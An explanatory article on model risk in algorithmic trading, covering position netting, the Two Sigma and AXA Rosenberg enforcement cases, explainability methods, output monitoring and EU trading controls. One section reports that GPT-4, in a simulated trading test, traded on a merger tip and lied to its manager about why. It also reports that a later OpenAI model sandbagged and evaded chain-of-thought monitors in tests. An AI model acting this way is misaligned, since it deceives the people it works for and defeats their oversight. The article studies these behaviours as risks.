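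*Is It Possible to OD on Alpha?* (2014) describes the effect with a formula for two strategies. T₁ and T₂ are the amounts they trade, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights in the portfolio. Their combined trading is w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ without any crossing and falls to |w₁T₁ − w₂T₂| with complete crossing. Two equally weighted strategies that trade equal amounts in opposite directions therefore send no trades to the market, no matter how much each one trades.

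Most real cases lie in between. In an example from *Turnover of investment portfolio via covariance matrix of returns* (2024), one strategy needs to trade 1.2 million roubles' worth of Russian shares and another 300,000 roubles' worth. Crossing, which cancels opposite trades, cuts the orders that reach the exchange from 1.5 million to 1.2 million roubles. The paper distinguishes this from netting, which cancels opposite positions. In its model, each strategy keeps its own capital and holdings, even when another strategy holds the opposite position.

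Similarly, programs A to D can each have a large position in the fund's internal books while the fund as a whole owns 10,000 shares. The fund's broker may have a record of only those 10,000. To report the gross figure, the fund needs its own ledger of what each program holds, including trades crossed internally. *A Spectral Model of Turnover Reduction* notes that accounting for crossing exactly requires detailed position and trade data. It also predicts that crossing will increase, on average, as a firm combines more signals. A fund with hundreds of signals may therefore report fairly low total trading while its programs trade heavily with one another.

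### Figures that would have shown the risk

The gross position (G) is the easiest figure to add to the report. Once the fund has the ledger, a computer can calculate it instantly, and overseers have only one more number to read. They can also combine it with the net position (N) to find the size of each side. The long holdings are (G + N)/2 = 800,000 shares, and the short holdings are (G − N)/2 = 790,000 shares.

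A trader who saw those figures would know that the small net position came from two large ones. But gross positions are large in any fund that deliberately buys some shares and shorts others, so a large gross figure is weak evidence of a problem. It also does not show which holdings would disappear together. If A and B had been the programs reading the news score, withdrawing the score would have moved the position only from +10,000 to −10,000, a sale of 20,000 shares. The net and gross figures before the withdrawal would have been the same as in the original example.

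The fund can distinguish these two situations by calculating its exposure by input source, which is how far its position would change if a given input disappeared. For the news score, the change is 800,000 shares when A and C read it and 20,000 shares when A and B do.

To produce this figure, the fund first needs a register of which programs read which inputs. Direct readers are easy to list, but a program may also depend on the score indirectly, for instance by using a volatility forecast from another program that reads it. The fund then has to rerun its programs with each input removed. With 200 inputs, that means 200 extra runs for every report, and testing every pair of inputs would take another 19,900. Most funds could manage the single removals overnight but would struggle to repeat them every minute. Someone must also decide what "removed" means, since a missing score, a neutral score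 and an old score can lead to different trades.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, treats it as sound practice to assess the risk of models together as well as individually, partly because models can rely on common data. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it has little bearing on most investment funds.

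Attribution by signal splits a position or a profit among the signals that led to it. If a forecast is a weighted sum, each signal contributes its weight times its value. If the share in the example rises by $1, the trader's screen shows a profit of $10,000. Attribution shows a gain of $800,000 from the news score and a loss of $790,000 from past prices. Most traders who saw those two figures would ask what was causing them.

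Dividing gains and losses among individual signals mainly takes storage, because the fund must keep the value and weight of every signal at the time of every trade. The calculation gets harder when a model combines signals more flexibly, since there may be several reasonable ways to divide the credit. The results also take effort to read, because a list of 200 signals will include some large gains and losses every day by chance. A trader who investigates all of them will have little time for anything else.

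### Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment manager that uses forecasts from computer models to decide what to buy and sell for clients. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), charged it with failing to deal reasonably with known weaknesses in these models, and Two Sigma settled in January 2025. It repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, according to the SEC (2025). The settlement also covered a separate breach of a rule that protects whistleblowers.

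ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports the SEC's finding that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters (the stored numbers that govern how a model behaves) for some of Two Sigma's trading models. Staff had pointed out this weakness, and the firm took four years to address it.

In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee who had designed some of the firm's models. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu altered at least 14 models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while he told the firm that the altered models' forecasts were unique. It also alleges that the firm then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from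 its intended strategies.

When a fund combines ten forecasts equally, each has a weight of 10%. If one becomes a copy of another, the copied forecast has a weight of 20%, although the fund's settings still list ten models at 10% each. The fund then takes larger positions on that forecast than it meant to and is less diversified than it appears.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu changed the parameters after the firm had approved and released his models, and that he tested them on data that gave a false impression of how they would perform. The office puts his inflated pay for one year at about $23 million. These remain allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. In a December 2023 court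 filing, he denied responsibility for the losses and blamed the firm's weak controls and reckless decisions. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, which is fairly consistent with the SEC's case against the firm.

If the allegations are right, staff spent about 21 months looking at approved models whose forecasts seemed independent of each other. *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud*, an article in the local newspaper West Side Spirit, reports that the changes produced $450 million in unintended gains, some of them in funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invest, and $170 million in losses for other clients. The net gain of $280 million would have improved the firm's total, which may have reassured staff. The clients who lost money had lower returns, but a fund can have a poor year for many reasons.

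According to the prosecutors, the firm itself uncovered the scheme, and Wu responded by making further changes to hide what he had done. Their announcement doesn't describe how the firm found out. *West Side Spirit* dates his suspension to August 2023, and the prosecutors say the firm dismissed him in 2024.

The extra figures from the four-program example might not have helped much here. A gross position wouldn't reveal a copied forecast, and attribution by model would have listed the copies on separate lines, making the portfolio look more diversified than it was. Comparing the forecasts directly would have been more useful. A computer can easily compare all 4,950 pairs among 100 models, and staff would need to see only the pairs that had become much more alike since approval. An automatic record of every parameter change would have been simpler still, provided that the people with access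 to the parameters couldn't edit the record.

### AXA Rosenberg

The error at AXA Rosenberg, an American investment group, began as an accident. The group's managers had one tool for making investment decisions, a model that fed the results of an alpha model and a risk model into a portfolio optimiser. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), whose findings the companies neither admitted nor denied when they settled.

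In April 2007 the group introduced a new version of the risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model reported in decimals and others in percentages, but the code didn't convert the decimals so that the optimiser could compare them. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to common factor risks, such as a fall in the oil industry, which affect many shares at once. Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and the group's simulations before the launch didn't reveal the mistake.

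Such an error is easy to miss in a total, as some invented figures show. Suppose a share has a yearly risk of 25% from events at the company and 20% from its industry. If the two are unrelated, the total risk is √(25² + 20²), or about 32%. If the industry figure arrives as 0.20 and the optimiser reads it as 0.20%, the total becomes √(25² + 0.2²), or about 25%. That is an ordinary risk for a share, so the total doesn't look wrong. But the optimiser now treats industry risk as almost zero, and it will buy too much of whichever industry has the best forecasts.

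Clients complained of poor returns and of having too much money in certain industries, and by early 2009 these complaints had led a team in London to begin testing the model. The totals had shown a symptom of the error before anyone found the cause. But the error ran through the financial crisis, which could also have explained the poor returns. In July 2009, when some staff already knew about the error, the group was still telling a client that market volatility was to blame.

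An employee found the mistake in June 2009 while comparing the existing risk model with its planned replacement. A breakdown of the optimiser's risk estimate by component, with only a few numbers per portfolio, could have revealed it two years earlier, because the line for common factors would have dropped sharply in April 2007.

From June 2009, the error stayed hidden because Barr Rosenberg, the group's co-founder and chairman, told the employees who knew about it to keep quiet and to leave it in place until the new model was ready, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). Only he and a small group of long-time staff had full access to the code, and none of that group had compliance duties. When a director asked about the model's poor performance at a board meeting in October, Rosenberg said he was not aware of significant mistakes.

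The London team was close to finding the error by August, and some of the employees admitted it to the team in early September. Later that month an investment committee approved the correction, though some of its members didn't know that they were correcting an error. The group fixed its US portfolios in September and the others by early November. An employee told the chief executive about the error in late November. The group informed the SEC's examiners on 31 March 2010, the day they arrived at its offices, and its clients on 15 April, almost ten months after the discovery and three years after the faulty code went live.

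The error affected 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them an estimated $216.8 million. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, made the estimate by working out for each month how much extra common factor risk a portfolio might have carried and how that affected its return. The SEC attributes only part of the poor performance to the error. The group repaid the full amount, and its companies paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a bar from the investment industry, also without admitting or denying the findings. These were the first enforcement actions over an error in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*.

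The error is undisputed because the firm acknowledged in a letter to clients that it had significantly understated common factor risks and had failed to report the problem fully and promptly. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* summarised the letter at the time. The findings about who ordered the silence, however, are based on the settlements.

### Why firms rely on totals

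Neither firm could have solved its problem by having people review individual orders. If a program sends 20,000 orders in a day, a person who spends ten seconds on each would need more than 55 hours to review them all. And the orders at AXA Rosenberg would have looked normal anyway, since buying shares in an oil company is not unusual.

Totals are also the right figures for some purposes. If the share price in the four-program example falls by $1, the fund loses $10,000 on its net position of 10,000 shares, however many programs it runs. Calculating the loss from its gross position of 1,590,000 shares would greatly overstate it. Position limits exist to cap such losses, so a firm has good reason to apply at least some of them to net figures. Banks must also hold capital, money that can absorb losses, against the risk of their trading positions as a whole, and the rules let some long and short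 positions offset each other.

A single trade is weak evidence of whether a signal works. Suppose a signal predicts the direction of a price correctly 51% of the time, which can be very profitable for a firm that trades often and cheaply. Over 100 trades it will be right about 51 times, but pure guessing does at least that well almost half the time. Over 10,000 trades it will be right about 5,100 times. Guessing would average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the signal's result is two standard deviations above chance. A researcher has to combine thousands of results to detect such a small advantage.

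More detailed reports also take more attention to read. A fund with 200 inputs and 500 shares would have 100,000 exposures by input. Staff can't read them all, and if the fund sets an alert on each one, they will probably learn to ignore the alerts. A shorter report could list the ten inputs whose removal would cause the most trading, measured against each share's normal volume. In the four-program example, the news score would top that list.

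A firm could also store the details and produce a breakdown only when a total looks strange. This is cheaper, and it would have suited AXA Rosenberg, because clients there had been complaining about industry exposure for months. But a net position of 10,000 shares would not look strange, so nobody would ask for a breakdown. The fund in the example would have to run the test on a schedule, perhaps every night.

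## Explaining a model or checking its outputs

A report that lists every program's holdings lets overseers see the combined position, but it doesn't make a complex program easier to understand. If one of the programs is a neural network with thousands of parameters, nobody on the desk can explain the forecast behind its holdings.

Firms and regulators have two main answers to this. One is to demand an explanation, for example of why the model expects the euro to fall. The other is output monitoring, which means judging a model by the accuracy and effects of what it produces, because explanations of complex models have limits. A firm can do both, so the disagreement is mostly about how far checks on outputs can make up for a missing explanation.

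*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, distinguishes interpretability from explainability, which people often treat as the same thing. It calls a model interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings, as with a small decision tree, and explainable if someone can give a reason for its output. Explaining a neural network's output usually means applying a separate technique after the model has produced it. The paper treats explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor might accept an explanation for one use and reject it for another.

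### Dividing a forecast among its signals

Feature attribution extends attribution by signal to models more complex than a weighted sum. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is one of the most common methods among British financial firms. It uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the gains of a joint effort fairly among the participants.

Suppose a model normally predicts no price change. A favourable news score raises the forecast to 2 basis points, or to 6 if trading is quiet, while quiet trading alone has no effect. If the score is counted first, it adds 2 of the 6 basis points and quiet trading adds the other 4. If quiet trading is counted first, it adds nothing and the score adds all 6. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, so the score gets 4 basis points and quiet trading gets 2, which add up to the whole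 forecast.

For n signals, the Shapley value of signal i is φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. The sum runs over all n! orders of the signals, S is the set of signals that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the forecast when the model has only the signals in S. With 20 signals there are more than a million such sets, so software usually estimates the value from a sample. To run the model without a signal, the software often replaces that signal with its average.

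The method runs into trouble when signals overlap. Suppose a fund buys news scores from two vendors, A and B, whose scores almost always agree and average zero. In the past, prices rose by 10 basis points for each full point of score. These four invented models would fit that history about equally well:

| Forecast (basis points) | Forecast if A = B = 0.4 | Credit to A | Credit to B | Forecast if A = 0.4 and B = 0 |
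|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5A + 5B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30A − 20B | 4 | 12 | −8 | 12 |

All four models make the same forecast when the vendors agree, but the credit to vendor A ranges from 0 to 12 basis points. The models fit the past data almost equally well, so a few extra days of data could move the fitted weights from one row to another. If a manager used the weights to decide which subscription was less useful and should be cancelled, the choice would depend largely on chance.

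The credit each vendor gets also depends on how the software handles a missing score. If it estimates the score from the other vendor's instead of using the average, the forecast from the model 10A is 4 whether the software has only A, only B, or both. Each vendor then gets a credit of 2, although the model never uses B.

The fund could avoid the problem by treating the two scores as one group, which gets a credit of 4 from every model. That is enough for a manager who wants to know how much of the forecast came from news. But it would hide the +12 and −8 in the last row, which show that the model's forecast would triple if an outage at vendor B dropped its score to zero. The separate credits are unreliable evidence about which vendor predicts prices, but they accurately describe how that model uses its inputs.

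LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters the inputs slightly, reruns the model and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different output, such as "the dealer would have left its quotes unchanged if the news score had been above −0.1". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact may not match what the model did, and that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

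Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised a related concern in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech about possible future trading systems based on neural networks. He pointed out that the same simplified explanation can fit several models that differ in subtle ways. He argued that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that comes from the difference between the model and its simplified explanation. In the table, "the model follows the news" is a fair summary of all four models, but a manager who relied on it would be unprepared for how the last one behaves when the vendors disagree.

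### Where attribution stops

A firm can extend an attribution to the inputs of earlier programs as long as it can rerun each program with altered inputs. Suppose its own software produces a news score of +0.4, with 0.3 from the headline and 0.1 from the rest of the article. If the forecast in basis points is 10 times the score, the headline contributes 3 basis points and the rest contributes 1.

If the firm buys the score from a vendor, the attribution ends at "vendor score, 4 basis points". To go further, the firm would have to send the vendor altered versions of the article and see how the score changed, but a normal news feed only delivers scores for published articles. When software scored the SPS Commerce announcement as good news for NetSuite, a buyer of NetSuite shares could have learned from an attribution that the purchase was due to the news score, but not that the article was about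 another company.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. Regulators differ on how firms should handle such models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model using the best information available.

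US bank regulators now take a position closer to Japan's. In guidance issued in April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method. They still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it, and to keep comparing its outputs with what later happens. A trading firm can make that comparison without the vendor's help, which is one reason output monitoring appeals to buyers of signals.

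### The case for judging outputs

FMSB expects attempts to explain complex models to run into practical limits and wants firms to put more of their effort into monitoring outputs. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Staff can measure the accuracy of a forecast afterwards, even if nobody can divide it among its inputs.
2. Automatic limits outside the model cap the losses from a bad forecast.
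3. Confidence in the use of a model therefore doesn't have to depend on interpreting it.

As a minimum standard for validation, FMSB also requires a model to produce the same output under equivalent conditions. FMSB still sees some value in interpretation, but it doesn't want a firm to reject an accurate model just because the firm can't explain it.

The argument is convincing for many input modules. Suppose a model forecasts the trading volume in 500 US shares for each minute of the 390-minute trading day. Staff can check all 195,000 forecasts by the evening. If the model has been getting worse, the errors will probably show it within days, whereas an attribution for each forecast would give staff far more to read and might not reveal the decline. A bad volume forecast also has a limited effect, since it changes the timing of a trade someone has already decided to make.

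### What a good record can miss

A record of accurate forecasts covers only the conditions that occurred while the firm was keeping it. Suppose a market state arises on average once in 2,500 trading days, or about every ten years. A firm that has monitored its model for 500 days has an 82% chance of never having seen that state. The four models in the table would also have nearly identical records until the day the vendors disagreed.

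Neural networks can also respond sharply to very small changes. Hall cites an experiment in which researchers altered an image of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, yet a network confidently labelled it a gibbon. He asks whether a tiny change in market prices could turn a "buy" signal into a "strong sell". If it did, staff would find it very hard to tell whether the model had made an error or had found something important in the prices. Hall raises this as a possibility, not as something he has seen in markets.

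Explanations arguably have the same weakness as output monitoring, since an attribution of last year's forecasts covers only last year's conditions. The firm can instead test the model on invented inputs, such as a sudden gap between the two vendors' scores. But someone has to think of that test, and the credits of +12 and −8 would be a good reason to try it. Explanation is therefore useful here mainly for deciding which outputs to check.

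The limits would still apply in an unfamiliar market, but they cap a loss only roughly. A program with a position limit of $10 million can lose $2 million without breaching it if the price suddenly drops 20%.

Accuracy can also be misleading if a model's trades affect the prices it predicts. FMSB describes a reinforcement-learning program that treats short-term price rises as a signal to buy, even when its own buying causes them. It buys faster and the price rises further. Staff who checked its forecasts for the next few minutes would find them very accurate. They could uncover the problem by comparing periods when the program traded with periods when it only forecast, or by checking whether prices fell back after it stopped buying.

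The same FMSB case study includes a form of misconduct that accuracy checks and limits could both miss. Two dealers use reinforcement learning to quote prices for corporate bonds, and each program adjusts its quotes and order sizes to improve its results. A program with a buy order to fill may learn to place a large sell order and quickly cancel it, because other traders see the sell order and expect lower prices, which makes the buy order more likely to trade. This is spoofing, which market rules prohibit, although legal responsibility may also depend on intent.

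Spoofing would improve the program's results. Each order could be within the size limit, and the sell order would never trade, so it wouldn't change the firm's position. FMSB calls such behaviour conceptually possible but gives no example of it happening, so its frequency is unknown. Still, the possibility shows that accurate forecasts and capped losses don't guarantee acceptable conduct.

FMSB proposes adding detective controls, which search a system's past actions for signs of a problem. A simple one might flag a program that repeatedly cancels large sell orders just after it buys. This is a good response to the spoofing example, but it adds to the original argument the premise that someone can describe the prohibited pattern in advance. Legitimate dealers also cancel many orders as prices change, so a broad rule would produce false alarms. A narrow rule might miss a program that used three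 medium-sized orders instead of one large one.

An explanation could help here too. If an attribution showed that the program's large sell orders depended heavily on whether it had a buy order waiting, a compliance officer would have good reason to investigate.

Models that keep learning are also harder to check, because part of their record comes from earlier versions. As the previous section showed, a firm needs about 10,000 trades to distinguish a signal that is right 51% of the time from guessing. If the model updates itself after every 1,000 trades, that record combines ten versions. This may not matter if each update is small, but Hall warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training completely overwrites relationships that a network had learned earlier. Most of the record would then come from versions that differ substantially from the current model.

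Besides the real-time controls that FMSB wants for such models, a firm could freeze its model for a month at a time and test each new version before using it, though the model would then adapt more slowly. Hall suggests a more cautious approach, in which researchers use deep learning to find new signals and then build them into more traditional and predictable algorithms. He understood this to be current practice in 2024.

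Output monitoring therefore works best for a model that stays the same between reviews, makes many forecasts and doesn't influence the results used to judge it. The currency dealer's program for adjusting quotes makes many decisions, but it adapts to live conditions and its quotes affect which trades it gets.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors of financial firms in general could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability frequently, monitor its outputs and be ready to stop using it quickly. They also suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones on substantially different inputs. That comparison would be useful in trading, because a complex model that is only slightly more accurate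 in ordinary markets may not be worth the uncertainty about how it behaves in unusual ones.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models seem easier to explain because they can write down their reasons. Reasoning models also produce a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the answer. If a model scores an earnings call at −0.5 and writes that the chief executive sounded cautious about profit margins, an analyst can check whether he did. But even if he did, his caution may have had no effect on the score.

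Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that such explanations may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. They cite 2025 work by Ameisen and colleagues, who partly traced the internal steps between a prompt and its response in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Such tracing examines the computation directly, but it is incomplete and much harder than reading a model's written explanation.

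A trading firm can test a stated reason by changing the input. It could delete the remark about margins and have the model score the call again. If the score stays at −0.5, the remark probably wasn't the main cause. The firm should repeat the test several times, since a language model's output is partly random and can differ for the same input. This randomness also makes FMSB's standard of reproducible outputs harder to meet. If two remarks are each enough to produce the low score, deleting only one will leave it unchanged, so the test has the same problem with overlapping inputs as Shapley values do.

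A model's stated reasons can also be deceptive. In 2023, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated company under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about a forthcoming merger and, in some runs, traded on it even though it had been told the company didn't allow this. It then gave its simulated manager a different reason for the trade, though its private reasoning often acknowledged the tip. A manager who reads only the final report can therefore miss what the private reasoning would reveal. The researchers designed the situation to create pressure, and no real money was involved, so the experiment doesn't show how often a working trading system would behave this way.

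That private reasoning may be getting harder to rely on. A mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described monitoring a model's chain of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a decline in monitorability, meaning how well people or software can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed badly without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

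These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company also reports finding no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The reported decline is credible even though OpenAI ran the tests itself, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

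The tests suggest that a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong with a trade, though they didn't involve trading and don't show that Astra hides its reasons in normal use. Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to investigate. A compliance officer would do better to compare the written reasons with records of what the model had read before it traded.

### What the authorities ask for

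In February 2026, FMSB cited SR 11-7, the American guidance on models. Regulators replaced it that April, after 15 years. The new guidance lets banks choose how to check whether a model's design is sound. For some models, measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical than studying the theory behind the design. The regulators also recommend comparing outputs with real-world results. FMSB's approach is compatible with this guidance.

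The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing rapidly. For a bank with a trading system like the FMSB dealer's, it would apply to the machine-learning model that forecasts the euro but not to the language model that produces the news score. The bank's general risk management is still supposed to cover the language model. Compliance with the guidance is voluntary, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary by one of the three regulators, states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. In April, they also planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

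The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued principles on model risk in 2023. FMSB says these apply equally to AI and traditional models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the PRA counts a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity. Under guidelines like these, a more complex model tends to get a higher risk rating and therefore closer scrutiny. So a British bank may be able to use a model it can't fully explain, but should expect to do more work to justify and monitor it.

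India has stricter rules for a different group of users, individual investors who use algorithms through brokers. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, set out the rules in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). An algorithm is a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and users can replicate it, and a "black box" if users don't know the logic and can't replicate it. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report.

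The Indian rule deals mainly with secrecy. A simple strategy such as "buy when the price rises above its 50-day average" is a black box if the provider keeps it secret. Users could replicate a neural network whose provider publishes everything, but it is harder to classify because SEBI also expects the logic of a white box to be understandable. The provider of a black box must tell the exchange that it has written the research report, but the circular doesn't require it to show the report to investors, so they may learn nothing about why the algorithm trades.

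Re-registering an algorithm after each change in its logic directly addresses the problem of records that no longer match the model. This would be hard to apply to a model that adjusts itself every day, unless the exchanges don't count routine adjustments as changes in logic. SEBI left the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs fresh approval.

The National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) states that a research analyst who wants to offer a black box must also become an approved algorithm provider, and that a provider can't host black boxes for several outside analysts. Providers' strategies must run on the broker's servers, which gives the broker more control over risk. SEBI (2025) postponed the start of the rules twice, and they have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. By November, SEBI was preparing broader guidelines on AI in capital markets,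 according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

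## Limits, alerts and kill switches inside the firm

A firm can limit what a model does even if it can't fully explain the model. The law requires such limits on orders sent to trading venues. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, contains the EU's detailed rules, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. The American counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges.

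RTS 6 lists specific controls, while the American rule mostly states what the controls must achieve, judging by the summary in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Subsection (b) requires a documented system of risk controls. Subsection (c) requires controls reasonably designed to prevent both erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. Subsection (e) requires the firm to review the controls regularly and its chief executive to certify them.

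The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, gave non-binding guidance on how firms should apply RTS 6 in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how well ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, apply it.

An invented example shows what the controls can and can't catch. A vendor's software confuses Acme with another company and gives Acme a news score of +0.5 when the correct score is zero. A trading program responds by buying 500 Acme shares every 30 seconds at about $50 each. Each order is worth about $25,000, a normal size for this program.

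| Control in RTS 6 | What it reads | When it acts | Effect on the Acme purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (Articles 5–8) | The program's behaviour in tests | Before release and after substantial changes | None, unless the tests covered wrong scores |
| Price collar (Article 15) | The order's price | Before the order leaves | None |
| Maximum order value and volume (Article 15) | The order's size | Before the order leaves | None |
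| Message limit (Article 15) | The number of messages to the venue | Before the order leaves | None at this pace |
| Execution throttle (Article 15) | How often the strategy has run | At a preset count | Stops the program at that count |
| Market and credit risk limits (Article 15) | The firm's exposure | Before the order leaves | Stop the buying at the limit |
| Real-time alerts (Article 16) | Trading activity | Within five seconds of an event | Depends on what the firm treats as unusual |
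| Kill switch (Article 12) | Nothing, since someone must decide to use it | Immediately | Cancels open orders but leaves the shares already bought |
| Surveillance for manipulation (Article 13) | Orders and trades | By the next trading day | Probably none |
| Self-assessment (Article 9) | Systems, strategies and procedures | Once a year | Might reveal that nobody checks the scores |

### Testing before release

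Under Article 5, a firm needs a clear method for testing an algorithm, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The method must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Article 7 requires the firm to run these tests away from its live systems. Article 6 adds a check that the program communicates properly with the trading venue and correctly processes the venue's data. Before release, the firm must also limit the positions the algorithm can take and the number of instruments it can trade, orders it can send and venues it can use (Article 8).

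Article 10 requires a yearly stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. If a firm's peak was 3 million messages, it has to show its systems can handle 6 million. The test does not check whether the messages make sense.

Testing before release can show that a program mishandles scores, for example by treating a missing score as good news, but it can't detect a false score that arrives later. If the firm tested the program with a falsely favorable score for Acme, the program would buy the shares, as its designers intended. That test would be useful mainly for measuring how much it buys.

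A firm must test again after a substantial change. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a model's weight on a news score rises by 1% a day, it doubles in 70 days, although no single day's change looks important. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component or replace a data feed. Its list, which it says is not exhaustive, doesn't include a vendor's update to the software behind an existing feed, which the buyer may not know about.

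The FCA found that firms released algorithms cautiously, in some cases by sending small pilot trades and studying the results. Simulation testing was weaker, and at some firms it lacked sophistication or didn't seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithm. Under Article 4 of RTS 6, a firm remains fully responsible even when it buys its trading software from a vendor.

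### Limits on orders and positions

Article 15 of RTS 6 contains the gateway controls. A price collar blocks orders outside a set range. With a collar of 5% around a price of $50, the program can buy Acme at up to $52.50, so an order at $50.02 passes. The limits on order value and volume are meant to stop unusually large orders, so they wouldn't block an order for 500 shares.

The execution throttle disables a strategy after it has run a preset number of times, until a designated person turns it back on. If the limit is 100 runs, the throttle stops the Acme purchases after 50 minutes, when the firm holds $2.5 million of shares. It would also stop a strategy that had traded correctly all 100 times. ESMA accepts that throttles don't suit every strategy, but it expects a firm that doesn't use one to justify that choice in its annual self-assessment.

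A position limit of $5 million stops the buying after 200 orders, or 100 minutes. If the price then falls by 2% when the mistake becomes known, the firm loses $100,000. A limit of $1 million would stop the buying after 20 minutes and reduce the loss to $20,000. But the lower limit would reduce the profit on every correct score that justified a larger position, so a firm can't simply set all its limits very low.

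Limits on single programs can also miss an error that affects many of them. If ten programs each buy $5 million of a different share because of the same faulty feed, all ten stay within their limits and the firm holds $50 million of unwanted shares. Article 15 calls for controls, where appropriate, on exposure to individual clients, instruments, traders and desks, and on the firm as a whole. It doesn't list exposure by input source, which would have revealed the risk in the four-program fund described earlier.

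ESMA's briefing comes closest to addressing upstream signals. ESMA expects firms to set their pre-trade controls with the full range of possible signals in mind, including those from deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI. Suppose a program holds 1,000 shares for every 0.1 of a news score that runs from −1 to +1. Its position should never exceed 10,000 shares in either direction, so a limit just above that would catch a program that misreads the scale. But a false score of +0.4 would pass, because the resulting 4,000 shares are well within the normal range.

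ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can override, from hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override, even by splitting the order into smaller pieces. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds.

All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, an order that breached a control couldn't leave the firm's internal gateway. But the FCA was measuring compliance with RTS 6, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the controls protect against faulty signals. The FCA also found that some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and that some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked.

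### Alerts and the kill switch

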